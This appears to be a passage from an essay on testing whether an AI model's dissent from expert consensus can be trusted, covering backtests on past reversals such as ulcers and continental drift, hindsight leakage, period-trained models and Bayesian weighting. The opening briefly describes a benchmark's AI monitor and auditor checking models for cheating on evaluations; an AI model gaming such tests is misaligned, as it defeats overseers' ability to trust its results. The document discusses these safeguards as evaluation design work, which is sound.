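Simulation won't reveal a bad assumption that the statistician has built into both sets of trials, such as that patients take every tablet, so someone who runs drug trials should also read the protocol, and the cardiologists should have a chance to criticize it. TasteVal had similar safeguards. A separate AI monitor reviewed every proposed experiment, the model never saw the final test scores, and an auditor looked for cheating afterwards. The auditor found none in the final submissions of the leading current models, but Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the low rate of cheating partly to how carefully they designed the tasks and instructions.

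## Backtesting on past reversals of consensus

A new trial of the heart drug would take at least five years. Meanwhile, the health service can test the model on settled disputes. For example, it can show the model what doctors knew about stomach ulcers in 1984, ask whether they were right about the cause, and compare the answer with what researchers later found.

A backtest tries a method on past cases whose outcomes are now known but were unavailable to the method. Investors use backtests to see how a trading strategy would have done in earlier years. The most useful cases for a checker are consensus reversals, in which most experts abandoned a position because of better evidence. A good model should dispute those positions and accept the ones that held up. Its hit rate is the share of wrong consensus positions it disputes, and its false dissent rate is the share of correct ones it disputes.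 The checker needs both numbers because a model that disputed everything would have a hit rate of 100%.

### Three reversals and what people knew at the time

In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid and stress. Drugs that reduced acid healed ulcers, but the ulcers often came back when treatment stopped. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported on stomach examinations of 100 patients. Almost all of those with ulcers had a spiral-shaped bacterium. But a researcher had found no such bacteria in a 1954 study of more than 1,000 stomach samples. A model given only the evidence up to the end of 1984 would have a striking correlation but no trial. By the end of 1988 it would also have a trial in which ulcers returned much less often once treatment had cleared the bacteria. A US expert panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994. A model that was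 unsure in 1984 and disputed the acid theory in 1988 would have been about five years ahead of that panel.

Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift, the idea that the continents had moved apart, in 1912. By the end of 1930, the evidence for it included matching coastlines, the same fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and signs of ancient ice sheets in places that are now tropical. Most geologists rejected the idea, and they had a good reason to doubt it because nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent. Studies of magnetism in rocks and on the sea floor changed their minds in the 1950s and 1960s. A careful reader in 1930 might have given drift a 40% chance of being right, so the test should require the AI to give probabilities as well as verdicts.

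The third case is the most similar to that of the heart drug. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. At the end of 1988 there was good evidence that the drugs suppressed these beats, but no convincing evidence that they prevented deaths. In 1989 a large trial showed that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate.

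### Choosing the cases

The service should write down its rule for choosing cases, and the full list of cases, before testing any model on them. Otherwise it could drop the reversals the model misses, perhaps for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

A backtest in medicine can draw on a catalogue of 396 medical reversals that Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues published in 2019. They searched more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals for established practices that turned out to be no better than simpler or older ones. Heart disease was the most common area, with 20% of the reversals.

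The catalogue is a biased sample of medical mistakes. It includes only practices that someone doubted enough to pay for a trial, so it leaves out errors that nobody suspected. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results, and 92% of the trials took place in high-income countries. Common practices don't always have the support of nearly all specialists, so the service would have to check what guidelines and textbooks recommended at the time. Some of the trials may also have reached wrong conclusions.

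The catalogue contains no controls, meaning positions that held up. An earlier review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, covering ten years of one of the journals, found 363 articles that tested established practice, of which 146 reversed it and 138 reaffirmed it. The reaffirmed practices make good controls because somebody had doubted them too.

Controls should resemble the reversals in field, period and amount of dissent. If the control for the acid theory of ulcers were the claim that blood circulates, a model could do well just by disputing whatever looked controversial. A better control is the claim that HIV causes AIDS. Peter Duesberg, a respected virologist, disputed it in 1987, and the consensus held.

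### Freezing the evidence

For each case, the model gets an evidence pack containing only the papers, data and guidelines available at the cutoff. Whoever assembles the pack usually knows which view proved right, so they might include Marshall and Warren's paper because it became famous and leave out ten obscure papers on stress. A fixed rule prevents this, such as including every paper published by the cutoff that a given search finds.

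*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) sets out such rules for a related test, in which AI systems propose research questions. Software rejects any question that relies on a source from after the cutoff. Nobody may edit the questions after seeing later papers, which are kept in a separate collection. Leaks can still be hard to spot. One of Mao's comparison methods chose the most-cited papers from before 2021, but the citation counts came from a database that included later citations, so they favoured papers that had since become important or controversial. The service should not use current citation counts to choose what goes into a pack.

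The pack should also state the consensus position, because models are often wrong about what experts used to recommend. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 721 questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate when asked what an older guideline had recommended as when asked about the current version.

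### Scoring the answers

Suppose the service tests the model on 40 reversals and 200 controls, and counts the model as disputing a consensus position if it gives that position less than a 50% chance of being right. The model disputes the consensus in 24 of the reversals and 6 of the controls. Its hit rate is 24/40 = 60%, and its false dissent rate is 6/200 = 3%.

With this few cases, the true rates could be quite different. A common 95% interval for a rate contains every value p for which the observed share, x out of n, is within 1.96 standard errors:

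|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives an interval of about 45% to 74% for the hit rate and about 1.4% to 6.4% for the false dissent rate. Four times as many reversals would make the hit rate interval about half as wide.

The model was right in 24 of its 30 dissents, but that share depends on how often the consensus is wrong. In this test, one consensus position in six was wrong. The rate is probably much lower in practice, so a smaller share of the model's dissents would be right.

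The service should set the 50% threshold in advance. Lowering it to 30% would produce fewer false dissents and fewer hits, and someone who chose it after seeing the results could pick whichever looked best. The service should also compare the model with a simple rule, such as disputing every treatment that no large randomised trial supports. If that rule flags 23 of the reversals and only 7 controls, the model's judgement has added very little.

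### How hindsight gets in

The biggest problem is leakage, in which information from after the cutoff reaches the model and spoils the test. For example, the training data of a model released in 2026 includes the finding that bacteria cause ulcers. Even if the model is given only papers from before 1985, it may dispute the acid theory because it was trained on the answer.

Leakage can improve both scores. Suppose the model recognised 15 of the 40 reversals and disputed all of them. Then it disputed only 9 of the other 25, so its hit rate on cases it had to work out was 36%, with an interval of about 20% to 55%. If it also recognised 100 of the controls and accepted them all, its false dissent rate on the rest was 6%, twice the rate across all the controls.

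The easiest remedy is to tell the model to forget everything after the cutoff. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* and found it unreliable. The hardest questions were about something that a later event had affected, but didn't mention the event. A backtest has the same problem, because the question about ulcers doesn't mention the later trials. When simply told to forget, the models answered as if they didn't know about the event 39% to 62% of the time. The best prompts raised this to between 59% and 71% by having the model first restate its cutoff, recall relevant facts with their dates, or do both.

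Asking for careful reasoning can make the problem worse. When Asai and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, its success rate on these questions fell from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that reasoning leads a model to recall relevant facts, including those it is supposed to ignore. The other two models' success rates fell by less than 7 percentage points. All three are older than today's best models, which may follow such instructions better but also contain more information about later events.

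Another remedy is to disguise the case, for example by calling the bacterium "organism A". *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small open model chose between two explanations of the same evidence, such as Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of fast-moving matter. It picked the right one in 87% of trials when it saw the real names and in 48% when it didn't. Guessing would give 50%. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it was recalling the answers.

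Recall alone doesn't seem to explain its results. Two of the five cases were invented, so the model had no history to recall, yet real names raised the model's accuracy on them from 25% to 83%. Names may just make a case easier to understand. On the Einstein case, the model was right every time even without names, perhaps because it recognised the physics. Disguising a case can therefore make it harder to judge without making it unrecognisable. The service can check for recognition by asking the model afterwards to name the real drug or theory.

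A cleaner option is to use only reversals that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Herrera-Perez and colleagues' catalogue averages about 26 reversals a year over 15 years, so a model whose training data ended two years ago might have about 50 to be tested on. But such a model is already old, and its score wouldn't show how well its successor reasons.

### Models trained only on old text

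Researchers can avoid most leakage by training a model from scratch on text from before the cutoff. Two recent models trained this way are large enough to hold a conversation. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training data was 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

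Collections of old text include material written later than their dates suggest. Libraries add stamps and catalogue notes to scanned books, and a journal's recorded date may be the year of its first issue. Luo and colleagues traced their model's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a later volume of a series that had started before 1913. Talkie can state that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and name laws he signed.

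Later training, which teaches a model to answer questions, can also leak present-day knowledge if it uses answers written by a modern model. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers that used words from an old source passage, plus common words such as "the". Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out in *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) that the cutoff has to hold for the whole system people use, as well as for the original model. For a backtest, that includes any search tool and the software that turns scanned pages into text, since modern text-recognition models can insert present-day facts.

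Luo and colleagues measured leakage in two ways, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One was to calculate how surprising each model found a description of the event:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

P is the probability the model gives to that exact text. For models trained on old text, surprise began to rise around their training cutoff and was higher for later events, while for an ordinary modern model it stayed roughly flat.

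The other was to ask the models about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The table shows the results, along with scores on easy multiple-choice school science questions. Guessing gives about 25% on those questions, and a small modern model scored 77%.

| Model | Text up to | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff | School science |
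|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 43.3% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 55.8% |

The low leakage figures partly reflect how little these models can recall. TypewriterLM recalled only 6% of the events it should have been able to, so its training data could have included a good deal of later text without the test detecting it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, up to 0.9% of later events leaked.

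The models are also too weak for a serious backtest. On harder school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 28%, barely better than guessing. Part of the gap with modern models comes from questions that assume later knowledge. When Levine and colleagues compared Talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web text, removing such questions roughly halved the gap. But a model that struggles with school science could fail to spot the errors in a 1930 geology textbook because it can't follow the argument. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

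The dates also don't match, because nearly all the medical reversals that researchers have catalogued came from trials published after 2000, and neither model was trained on text that recent. Luo and colleagues mention other model families, built mostly for financial research, with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. The largest of these models has 4 billion parameters. For *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) trained a separate model on scientific papers, patents and educational web pages for every cutoff year from 2013 to 2025. The SciTBERT models turn a document into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with others. They could help find papers for an evidence pack without using hindsight, but they can't produce an argument that a guideline is wrong.

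### The relativity test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a famous version of this idea. Levine and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

The programmer Michael Hla built GPT-1900 for a similar purpose, to see whether a model could reach relativity and quantum mechanics from text written before 1900. When Hla described landmark experiments to it, the model produced some promising statements, such as that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but no theory. According to Luo and colleagues, GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models wrote freely, so even those statements may reflect later physics.

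No model has passed the relativity test, and passing would be only limited evidence that a model's dissents from expert consensus are reliable, because a single success would not show how often the model rejects correct theories. A model could also fail the test and still be a useful critic of guidelines, since inventing general relativity is far harder than noticing that a guideline rests on one flawed trial.

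### The backtests so far

Mao ran a pilot in astronomy in August 2026. The system being tested read 2,512 pre-2021 papers on the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system and produced ten research questions. Papers from 2021 to 2026 answered two of the questions, made progress on seven, and independently raised the last one but did not settle it. One of the two answers overturned an earlier finding that the planet HD 209458 b has surprisingly little water in its atmosphere. Three later analyses found a normal amount.

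People had edited the question that led to this apparently successful dissent. The system's first version of the question assumed the low water level was real, and editors rewrote it to ask whether it was real or an artefact. They made the change before the questions were frozen, but they were working in 2026 and could have known about the later papers. Mao acknowledges this risk and has published a log of the edits.

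A larger test compared ways of producing questions, with 125 questions for each. When GPT-4.1 read a sample of abstracts and proposed questions by itself, later papers touched on 96% of the questions but refuted the premise of none. In another method, a simple program found pairs of abstracts that seemed to disagree, such as one reporting a molecule on a planet and another reporting a failure to find it, and GPT-4.1 turned each pair into a question. Later papers refuted the premise of 13% of these. The second method did about as well with a 2024 cutoff, where most of the later papers appeared after GPT-4.1's training, so memory probably doesn't explain its advantage.

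This suggests that a checker should have software look for conflicting evidence before asking a model what is wrong with a consensus. Most apparent conflicts will be false alarms, though. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) reports that a reviewer examined 16 candidate conflicts between papers and found only one real contradiction.

Labellers also found it hard to agree on what had happened to each question. Two people labelled 90 outcomes, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.17 out of 1. Two leading AI models scored 0.60 with each other but no more than 0.21 with either person. A backtest on reversals needs clearer outcomes. Before the backtest, two people should independently label which positions were overturned, and the service should drop any case on which they disagree.

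Medicine has a larger collection of changed verdicts. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used Cochrane reviews to find 1,535 medical questions that reviewers had examined more than once. Each verdict is that the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The verdict had changed on 512 of the questions, which make up the MedChangeQA dataset. Without any documents to read, eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

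Vladika and colleagues interpret this as reliance on outdated knowledge, and note that older reviews have had more time to spread across the web. But a model choosing among the three verdicts at random would give the outdated one 33% of the time, so the results are only weak evidence that the models preferred old answers. They may mostly show that the models didn't know the current ones. The newest of these models came out in January 2025.

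MedChangeQA tests whether models can give the latest verdict, not whether they could have predicted it, but a backtest could still use its questions. The verdict changed on 512 of them, though many of these changes were from insufficient evidence to a firm verdict, so fewer than 512 are real reversals. The other 1,023 questions, where the verdict stayed the same, would make good controls because the same organisation reviewed them in the same way.

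As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full test, in which a model sees only the evidence available at a past date and judges a list of consensus positions that includes both reversals and matched controls. Mao's pilot limits the evidence this way but has no list of consensus positions. MedChangeQA includes verdicts that later changed, but it doesn't limit the model to evidence from before the change. So no one knows the hit rate or false dissent rate of any current model, and the 60% and 3% above are invented.

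The test that best avoids leakage will take years. On 17 August 2026 Mao froze 200 new questions, to be scored against papers published from 2027 to 2030. A health service could do the same with 240 current treatment guidelines by recording the model's verdict on each and waiting to see which are overturned. This would take longer than the single-trial forecasts described earlier, but it would test the model's dissents directly.

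### Whether past reversals resemble today's disputes

A list of famous cases makes dissent look more reliable than it was, because people remember dissenters who were right, as in the ulcer story, far more than those who argued just as confidently and were wrong. Models learn from books and articles that retell these stories, which may make them too ready to side with an outsider. Testing them on control cases where credible dissenters, like Duesberg, were wrong would reveal this bias.

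The kind of evidence behind a consensus has also changed. In 1984 no large trial had shown that stress or acid was the root cause of ulcers, and in 1988 none had shown that suppressing irregular heartbeats saved lives. A model could identify both gaps by checking whether anyone had run the right trial. The cardiologists who recommend the heart drug have six trials, and the dispute is about whether the largest one was sound. A model that is good at identifying missing trials may be much worse at finding faults in existing ones.

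The service should therefore report a separate hit rate for reversals of treatments that earlier trials had supported. There may be few of these. If only 8 of the 40 reversals are of this kind and the model disputes 3, its hit rate is 38%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 69%. That interval is too wide to help much with the heart drug, so the service would do better to collect more cases of this kind than to add famous reversals from other fields.

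Past reversals include only errors that researchers managed to find. Today's consensus may also contain errors that no affordable study could expose, and a backtest can't measure how well a model detects those.

The service also can't be sure that all its controls are correct. In the 1980s, large trials showed that beta-blockers saved lives after a heart attack, and for decades this would have seemed a safe control. Official guidance has since changed for patients whose hearts still pump normally. If 4 of the 200 controls are undiscovered mistakes, a model with a 60% hit rate would dispute two or three of them, and the service would wrongly count those among the six false dissents.

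## Deciding how far to believe the model

Suppose the health service's model really does dispute 60% of wrong consensus positions and 3% of right ones, as in the invented backtest. To work out how likely the cardiologists are to be wrong about the heart drug, the service also needs the base rate, which is the share of such consensus positions that are wrong.

If the base rate is 5%, then 50 of every 1,000 positions are wrong and 950 are right. The model disputes 30 of the wrong ones and 28 or 29 of the right ones, so only slightly more than half of its dissents are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

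odds that the consensus is wrong = odds before the dissent × (hit rate / false dissent rate)

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.60 / 0.03) ≈ 0.053 × 20 ≈ 1.05

Odds of 1.05 to 1 are a probability of 1.05/2.05, or about 51%. If the model disputed 10% of right positions instead of 3%, its dissent would multiply the odds by only 6, and the probability would be 24%.

The backtest also leaves the two rates uncertain. The least favourable ends of their 95% intervals (a hit rate of 45% and a false dissent rate of 6.4%) give a probability of 27%, and the most favourable ends give 74%. If the service uses the 38% hit rate for treatments that earlier trials had supported, which match the heart drug more closely, the probability is 40%.

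### How often a consensus is wrong

The base rate matters as much as the model's skill. The table shows the chance that the consensus is wrong after the model has disputed it.

| Base rate | If the model disputes 3% of right positions | If it disputes 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 6% |
| 5% | 51% | 24% |
| 10% | 69% | 40% |
| 25% | 87% | 67% |

Nobody knows which row is right for the heart drug. The most relevant evidence is a study by Mark Neuman and colleagues, described in the American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014). They followed 619 strong recommendations about heart disease from one edition of a guideline to the next. The guideline panels kept 80.0% of them, downgraded or reversed 9.2% and omitted 10.8%. Of the recommendations supported by several trials, the panels downgraded or reversed only 3.8%, according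 to NEJM Journal Watch.

Nearly all the heart drug's apparent benefit comes from one of its six trials. Panels did not keep 19% of the recommendations that rested on a single trial or on observational data, so 19% may fit better than the 3.8% base rate that six trials would seem to justify. Using 19% would raise the chance that the cardiologists are wrong from 44% to 82%.

Neither number is a true error rate. A panel may downgrade a treatment that works slightly less well than it thought, or omit one because a better treatment has replaced it. A useless treatment can also stay recommended through several editions if nobody tests it again.

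Counting trials instead of guidelines gives higher figures. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 medical reversals among 1,644 trials of established practices, or 24%. Systematic reviews had confirmed 209 of these, or 13% of the trials. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals among 495 trials of cancer treatments, also 13%. These rates are probably too high for an ordinary recommendation, because of the bias towards doubted practices noted earlier.

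A strict definition gives far fewer reversals. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) counted a reversal only when a later edition of a guideline advised against a practice and recommended nothing in its place. It found 11 reversals over 30 years across 129 guidelines, each of which contains many recommendations.

Even within one specialty, some recommendations have much more evidence than others. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* examines 76 heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, in which 14.1% of recommendations had the highest level of evidence and 46.0% had only expert opinion. A single base rate for "heart guidelines" would combine the best-supported recommendations with those based only on opinion.

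The disagreement is even wider outside medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the pessimistic induction, an argument that today's successful theories will eventually fall because so many successful theories of the past did. That would imply a very high base rate, but a list of famous failures is not a random sample of past theories. Vickers is more optimistic in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, arguing that people can identify some claims that will last.

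A checker can adjust the base rate for a particular field. Dellsén argues that experts who disagree on neighbouring questions deserve more trust where they agree. This holds if such disagreement is more likely when the consensus is justified than when it isn't. If cardiologists would disagree about doses 80% of the time when the consensus is justified and 50% of the time when it isn't, their disagreement multiplies the odds that the consensus is unjustified by 0.50/0.80. If we treat "unjustified" as "wrong", this lowers a base rate of 5% to about 3%.

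The service should choose its base rate before it sees the model's verdict, because afterwards it could easily pick one that supports the answer it prefers. It should also do the calculation with both a low and a high base rate. A base rate of 4% gives a 45% chance that the cardiologists are wrong, and 20% gives 83%. In both cases the dissent deserves investigation but doesn't settle whether they are wrong.

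### Adding the other checks

Each further result multiplies the odds by a factor, which is the chance of that result if the consensus is wrong divided by its chance if the consensus is right. The table starts from a base rate of 5%. All the percentages are invented, and the chances in each row assume the results in the rows above.

| Result | Chance if the consensus is wrong | Chance if it is right | Factor | Probability that the consensus is wrong |
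|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model disputes the consensus | 60% | 3% | 20 | 51% |
| Its key citations are accurate | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 56% |
| Its conclusion doesn't fit its own stated probabilities | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | 45% |
| The register study finds that mild kidney disease adds only 4 percentage points to the risk of death | 50% | 80% | 0.63 | 34% |

Accurate citations raise the probability only slightly, because most mistaken dissents would also cite real tables. Inaccurate citations would have mattered much more, because their factor of 0.05/0.20 = 0.25 would have cut the probability from 51% to 21%.

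The same result favoured the cardiologists' forecast over the model's by a factor of about 3, which is larger than the register study's factor. The factor of 3 compares how well the two forecasts predicted the kidney result. The drug could still be useless if mild kidney disease adds little risk, since chance or another difference between the patients could explain the gap in deaths.

### Counting the same evidence twice

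Multiplying separately calculated factors is correct only if the results are independent once one knows whether the consensus is right. It would be a mistake here because the checks share sources, models and assumptions. The citation check and the debate relied on the same trial reports, and the same model produced the dissent and the explanation that the register study tested.

Suppose the service asks a second company's model about the drug. This model has the same hit rate and false dissent rate as the first, and its answer also contradicts the consensus. Multiplying by 20 again would raise the odds from 1.05 to 21, which is a probability of 95%.

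But both models may be relying on the same table of patients' health. Suppose the second model agrees with the first 90% of the time when the first is right to disagree, and 60% of the time when it is wrong. The second dissent multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, which brings the probability to 61%. The service would have been nearly certain because it counted one observation twice.

Dellsén proves a general version of this point. Take two groups of experts whose members are each equally likely to accept a claim, and suppose the groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. By Bayes' rule:

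P(claim | agreement) = P(claim) × P(agreement | claim) / P(agreement)

The top of the fraction is the same for both groups, but people who follow one another agree more often overall. That makes the bottom larger, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the claim.

The wording of a question can also cause double counting. If the model reduces its confidence because most cardiologists disagree with it, and the service then combines its answer with the cardiologists' view, their view counts twice. Dellsén uses the example of a doctor giving a second opinion, who may avoid this by setting aside the first doctor's diagnosis. The service can likewise ask the model what the trials suggest, leaving aside what anyone has concluded from them.

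Bowkis and colleagues warn that some links between pieces of evidence will be unknown. As a precaution, the service can list what each check relies on, group the checks that would fail together, and estimate one factor for each group. For example, if the reports of the six trials misstate the patients' health, both the citation check and the debate will be misleading, so they belong in the same group.

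### Whether the verdict should replace other reasons

The Bayesian calculation treats the model's verdict as one piece of evidence. Some philosophers think an authority's verdict should instead replace a person's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view, called preemptionism, for human authorities. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) formulates a version for AI and argues against it.

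The case for preemptionism rests on track records. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and a person on 70%, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 questions, they will disagree on about 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those, or 79%. If the person can't tell which cases are the exceptions, any attempt to balance the two views will make them less accurate than always accepting the AI's answer.

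The usual objection to preemption is that the authority may have overlooked something the person knows. Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI, because users impressed by its record may assume it has already considered their reasons. A preemptionist can reply that people who override a better judge are usually wrong, and that someone with new information can give it to the AI and ask again.

Lange also objects that many AI systems give no reasons, so someone who abandons their own reasons is left with none. This objection is weaker for a language model that writes out a full argument, but the argument is little help to a checker who can't assess it.

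In the heart drug case, a preemptionist first has to decide whether the authority is the model or the cardiologists, since both qualify. If the model's dissents are right 51% of the time, it doesn't reliably beat the cardiologists when the two disagree, so the preemptionist would probably keep following the cardiologists. If the model disputed only 0.3% of correct positions, about 91% of its dissents would be right. The preemptionist would then believe that the drug is useless and disregard the cardiologists' reasons for recommending it.

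Lange defends the total-evidence view, on which the AI's verdict is added to a person's other reasons. The person should still defer by default to an AI with demonstrated superiority, but withhold or reconsider that deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- The AI shows systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
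- The person has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

When an AI disputes expert consensus, the third condition nearly always holds, unless the AI has proved more reliable than the experts. The model's inconsistent answers about the heart drug may also meet the second. On Lange's view, then, the service should not simply defer to the model, but the view doesn't specify how much weight to give the model's verdict. The Bayesian calculation can supply that weight, and 34% is a reasonable total-evidence answer given these invented numbers.

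A preemptionist would object that the health service is a poor judge of the other evidence, so including that evidence makes the answer worse. A defender of the total-evidence view can reply that accurate citations and register data are not a layperson's hunches, and that the calculation gives weak evidence little weight. This reply fails if the service has to guess the weights. For example, changing the register study's factor from 0.63 to 0.3 would lower the final probability from 34% to 20%.

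These views assume that an AI can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine epistemic expertise, however accurate their predictions. In reply to a similar argument, Majszak and Sartori (2026) argue in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that an AI could be a source of authority and trust without being an expert. Whoever is right, the model's disagreement can be evidence, just as a thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature although a thermometer is not an expert. The calculation depends on how often the model disputes wrong positions and how often it disputes right ones.

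### Epistemic modesty

Epistemic modesty is the view that people should normally believe what the relevant experts believe, however convincing they find an argument against the experts. Its supporters accept exceptions only for someone who can expect to do better than the experts in some cases and can tell which cases those are.

The argument for modesty relies on symmetry. If two equally capable people have studied the same evidence and disagree, neither has reason to think the other made the mistake. In a passage Dellsén quotes, Zagzebski similarly argues that people who trust themselves must also trust others who are just as able, careful and well placed. Experts are better placed than laypeople, so laypeople should give their own impressions very little weight.

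Critics point out that modesty would have kept people on the wrong side of every consensus reversal until the experts changed their minds. Supporters reply that it only has to do better than the alternatives, and they believe it does because dissenters are wrong more often than they are right. They also don't want researchers to stop challenging the consensus. A researcher can think the evidence favours an unpopular theory, say so and keep working on it, while accepting that the experts are more likely to be right.

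A modest checker would ignore how persuasive the model's report seems and give its opinion the same weight as each expert's. Suppose ten cardiologists each give the drug a 90% chance of working and the model gives it 20%. The average is 84%, which leaves a 16% chance that the drug is useless. If the ten cardiologists amount to three independent opinions because they rely on the same few sources, the average falls to about 73%.

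However, the argument for modesty isn't limited to human experts. A model with a better record than the cardiologists should get more weight than a single cardiologist. The backtest can show whether the model meets the two conditions for an exception. It barely meets them on these numbers, because its dissents are right only slightly more often than they are wrong, and it clearly fails to meet them if the base rate is 1%.

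Modesty also suggests that if the model has found something important, experts who see it should start to change their minds. The service could therefore show the analysis to 20 cardiologists who had no part in the guideline and ask for their estimates before and after. If 12 of them become much less confident in the drug, that is good evidence that the model's argument has merit. If none do, the argument is probably weaker than it looks, although the cardiologists could all share a mistaken assumption.

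### Believing and acting

Even a 51% chance that the drug is useless would not be a good reason to stop prescribing it. Dellsén uses the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing a claim, which is being disposed to feel that it is true, and accepting it, which is treating it as given for some purpose. The service can accept the guideline for prescribing and still doubt it enough to fund research.

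The decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose the drug saves either 20 lives per 1,000 patients or none, and its side effects do as much harm as two deaths per 1,000 patients. The table shows the harm from each policy in deaths or their equivalent, excluding the price of the drug.

| Policy | If the drug works (49%) | If it is useless (51%) | Expected harm per 1,000 patients |
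|---|---|---|---|
| Keep prescribing | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Stop | 20 | 0 | 9.8 |

Stopping would do nearly five times as much expected harm as continuing. Stopping becomes the better policy only when the chance that the drug works falls below 2/20, or 10%. The threshold would be higher for a drug with worse side effects. If the side effects did 10 deaths' worth of harm per 1,000 patients, the service should stop when the chance that the drug works is below 50%.

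A trial can be worthwhile even when confidence in the model is far too low to justify stopping the drug. In the trial described earlier, 4,300 patients would go without the drug. The expected result is 9.8 − 2.0 = 7.8 more deaths per 1,000 patients than if they kept taking it, or about 34 in total.

Suppose another 100,000 patients would start the drug after the trial reports, and the service would stop prescribing it if the treated half had at most 7 fewer deaths per 1,000. If the drug is useless, the trial has an 88% chance of giving that result, and stopping would avoid harm equivalent to 200 deaths. If the drug works, there is a 2% chance that the trial wrongly leads the service to stop, at a net cost of 1,800 deaths. The expected benefit is:

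0.51 × 0.88 × 200 − 0.49 × 0.02 × 1,800 ≈ 72

That is about twice the expected harm to the patients in the trial, though the ethical conditions for withholding the drug still apply.

If we use 34%, the probability after all the checks in the earlier table, the same calculation gives an expected benefit of 36 deaths avoided and an expected harm of 48 deaths. The trial would then be worthwhile only if more than about 133,000 patients would benefit from the result. Reanalysing the old trial's patient records doesn't withhold the drug from anyone, so the service could justify doing that at either probability.

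## Extending trust to questions that cannot be checked

Cardiologists recommend that people at high risk start taking the heart drug at 40. Suppose the model's next claim is that over the following 40 years, the drug's side effects will shorten more lives than the drug lengthens. No trial will run that long. Other claims have no test at all, such as the earlier one that two disorders psychiatrists treat as distinct are really one. All the checks so far depend on questions that someone can settle, so a checker who believes the claim about the drug is assuming that the model's success on those questions carries over to this one.

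That assumption can matter more than the track record. Suppose the model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions about five-year results. If its skill carries over fully, it will also be right 90% of the time about 40-year results, and if its skill doesn't carry over at all, it will do no better than a coin toss. A health service that thinks full carry-over is 60% likely, and otherwise expects none, should expect the model to be right this often:

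0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74

Grading another thousand five-year questions would make the service more certain of the 90% but would barely affect the 60%. To improve the 60% estimate, the service needs evidence about how success on one kind of question carries over to another.

### Forecasting as a laboratory

In a 2024 article for Forethought, Finnveden proposes a way to get some of this evidence. Forecasts about tomorrow's news produce so many results that a model can learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words. Forecasts one to twelve months ahead produce fewer results, but researchers can tell different systems to reason in different ways, verify that they do, and see which are most accurate. Forecasts more than a year ahead resolve too late to train on, so people have to judge the reasoning. Finnveden would use the medium-range forecasts to find out which kinds of argument,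 and which ways of working with an AI, lead people to the truth. People would then apply what they learned to the long-range forecasts.

Finnveden wants lessons that people can understand, such as that arguments from analogy tend to work badly. A 100,000-word prompt that gives good results for reasons nobody understands would not qualify. Someone who understands a lesson can ask whether the reason it worked still applies over 40 years.

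The health service could run a small experiment on drug trials that will report within a year. Suppose it has the model forecast 100 trials by reasoning from how each drug acts in the body, and another 100 by reasoning from trials of similar drugs. The model gets 54 right the first way and 72 the second, a gap of 18 percentage points with a margin of error of about 13. If the 40-year claim relies mainly on how the heart drug acts in the body, the service should trust the claim less.

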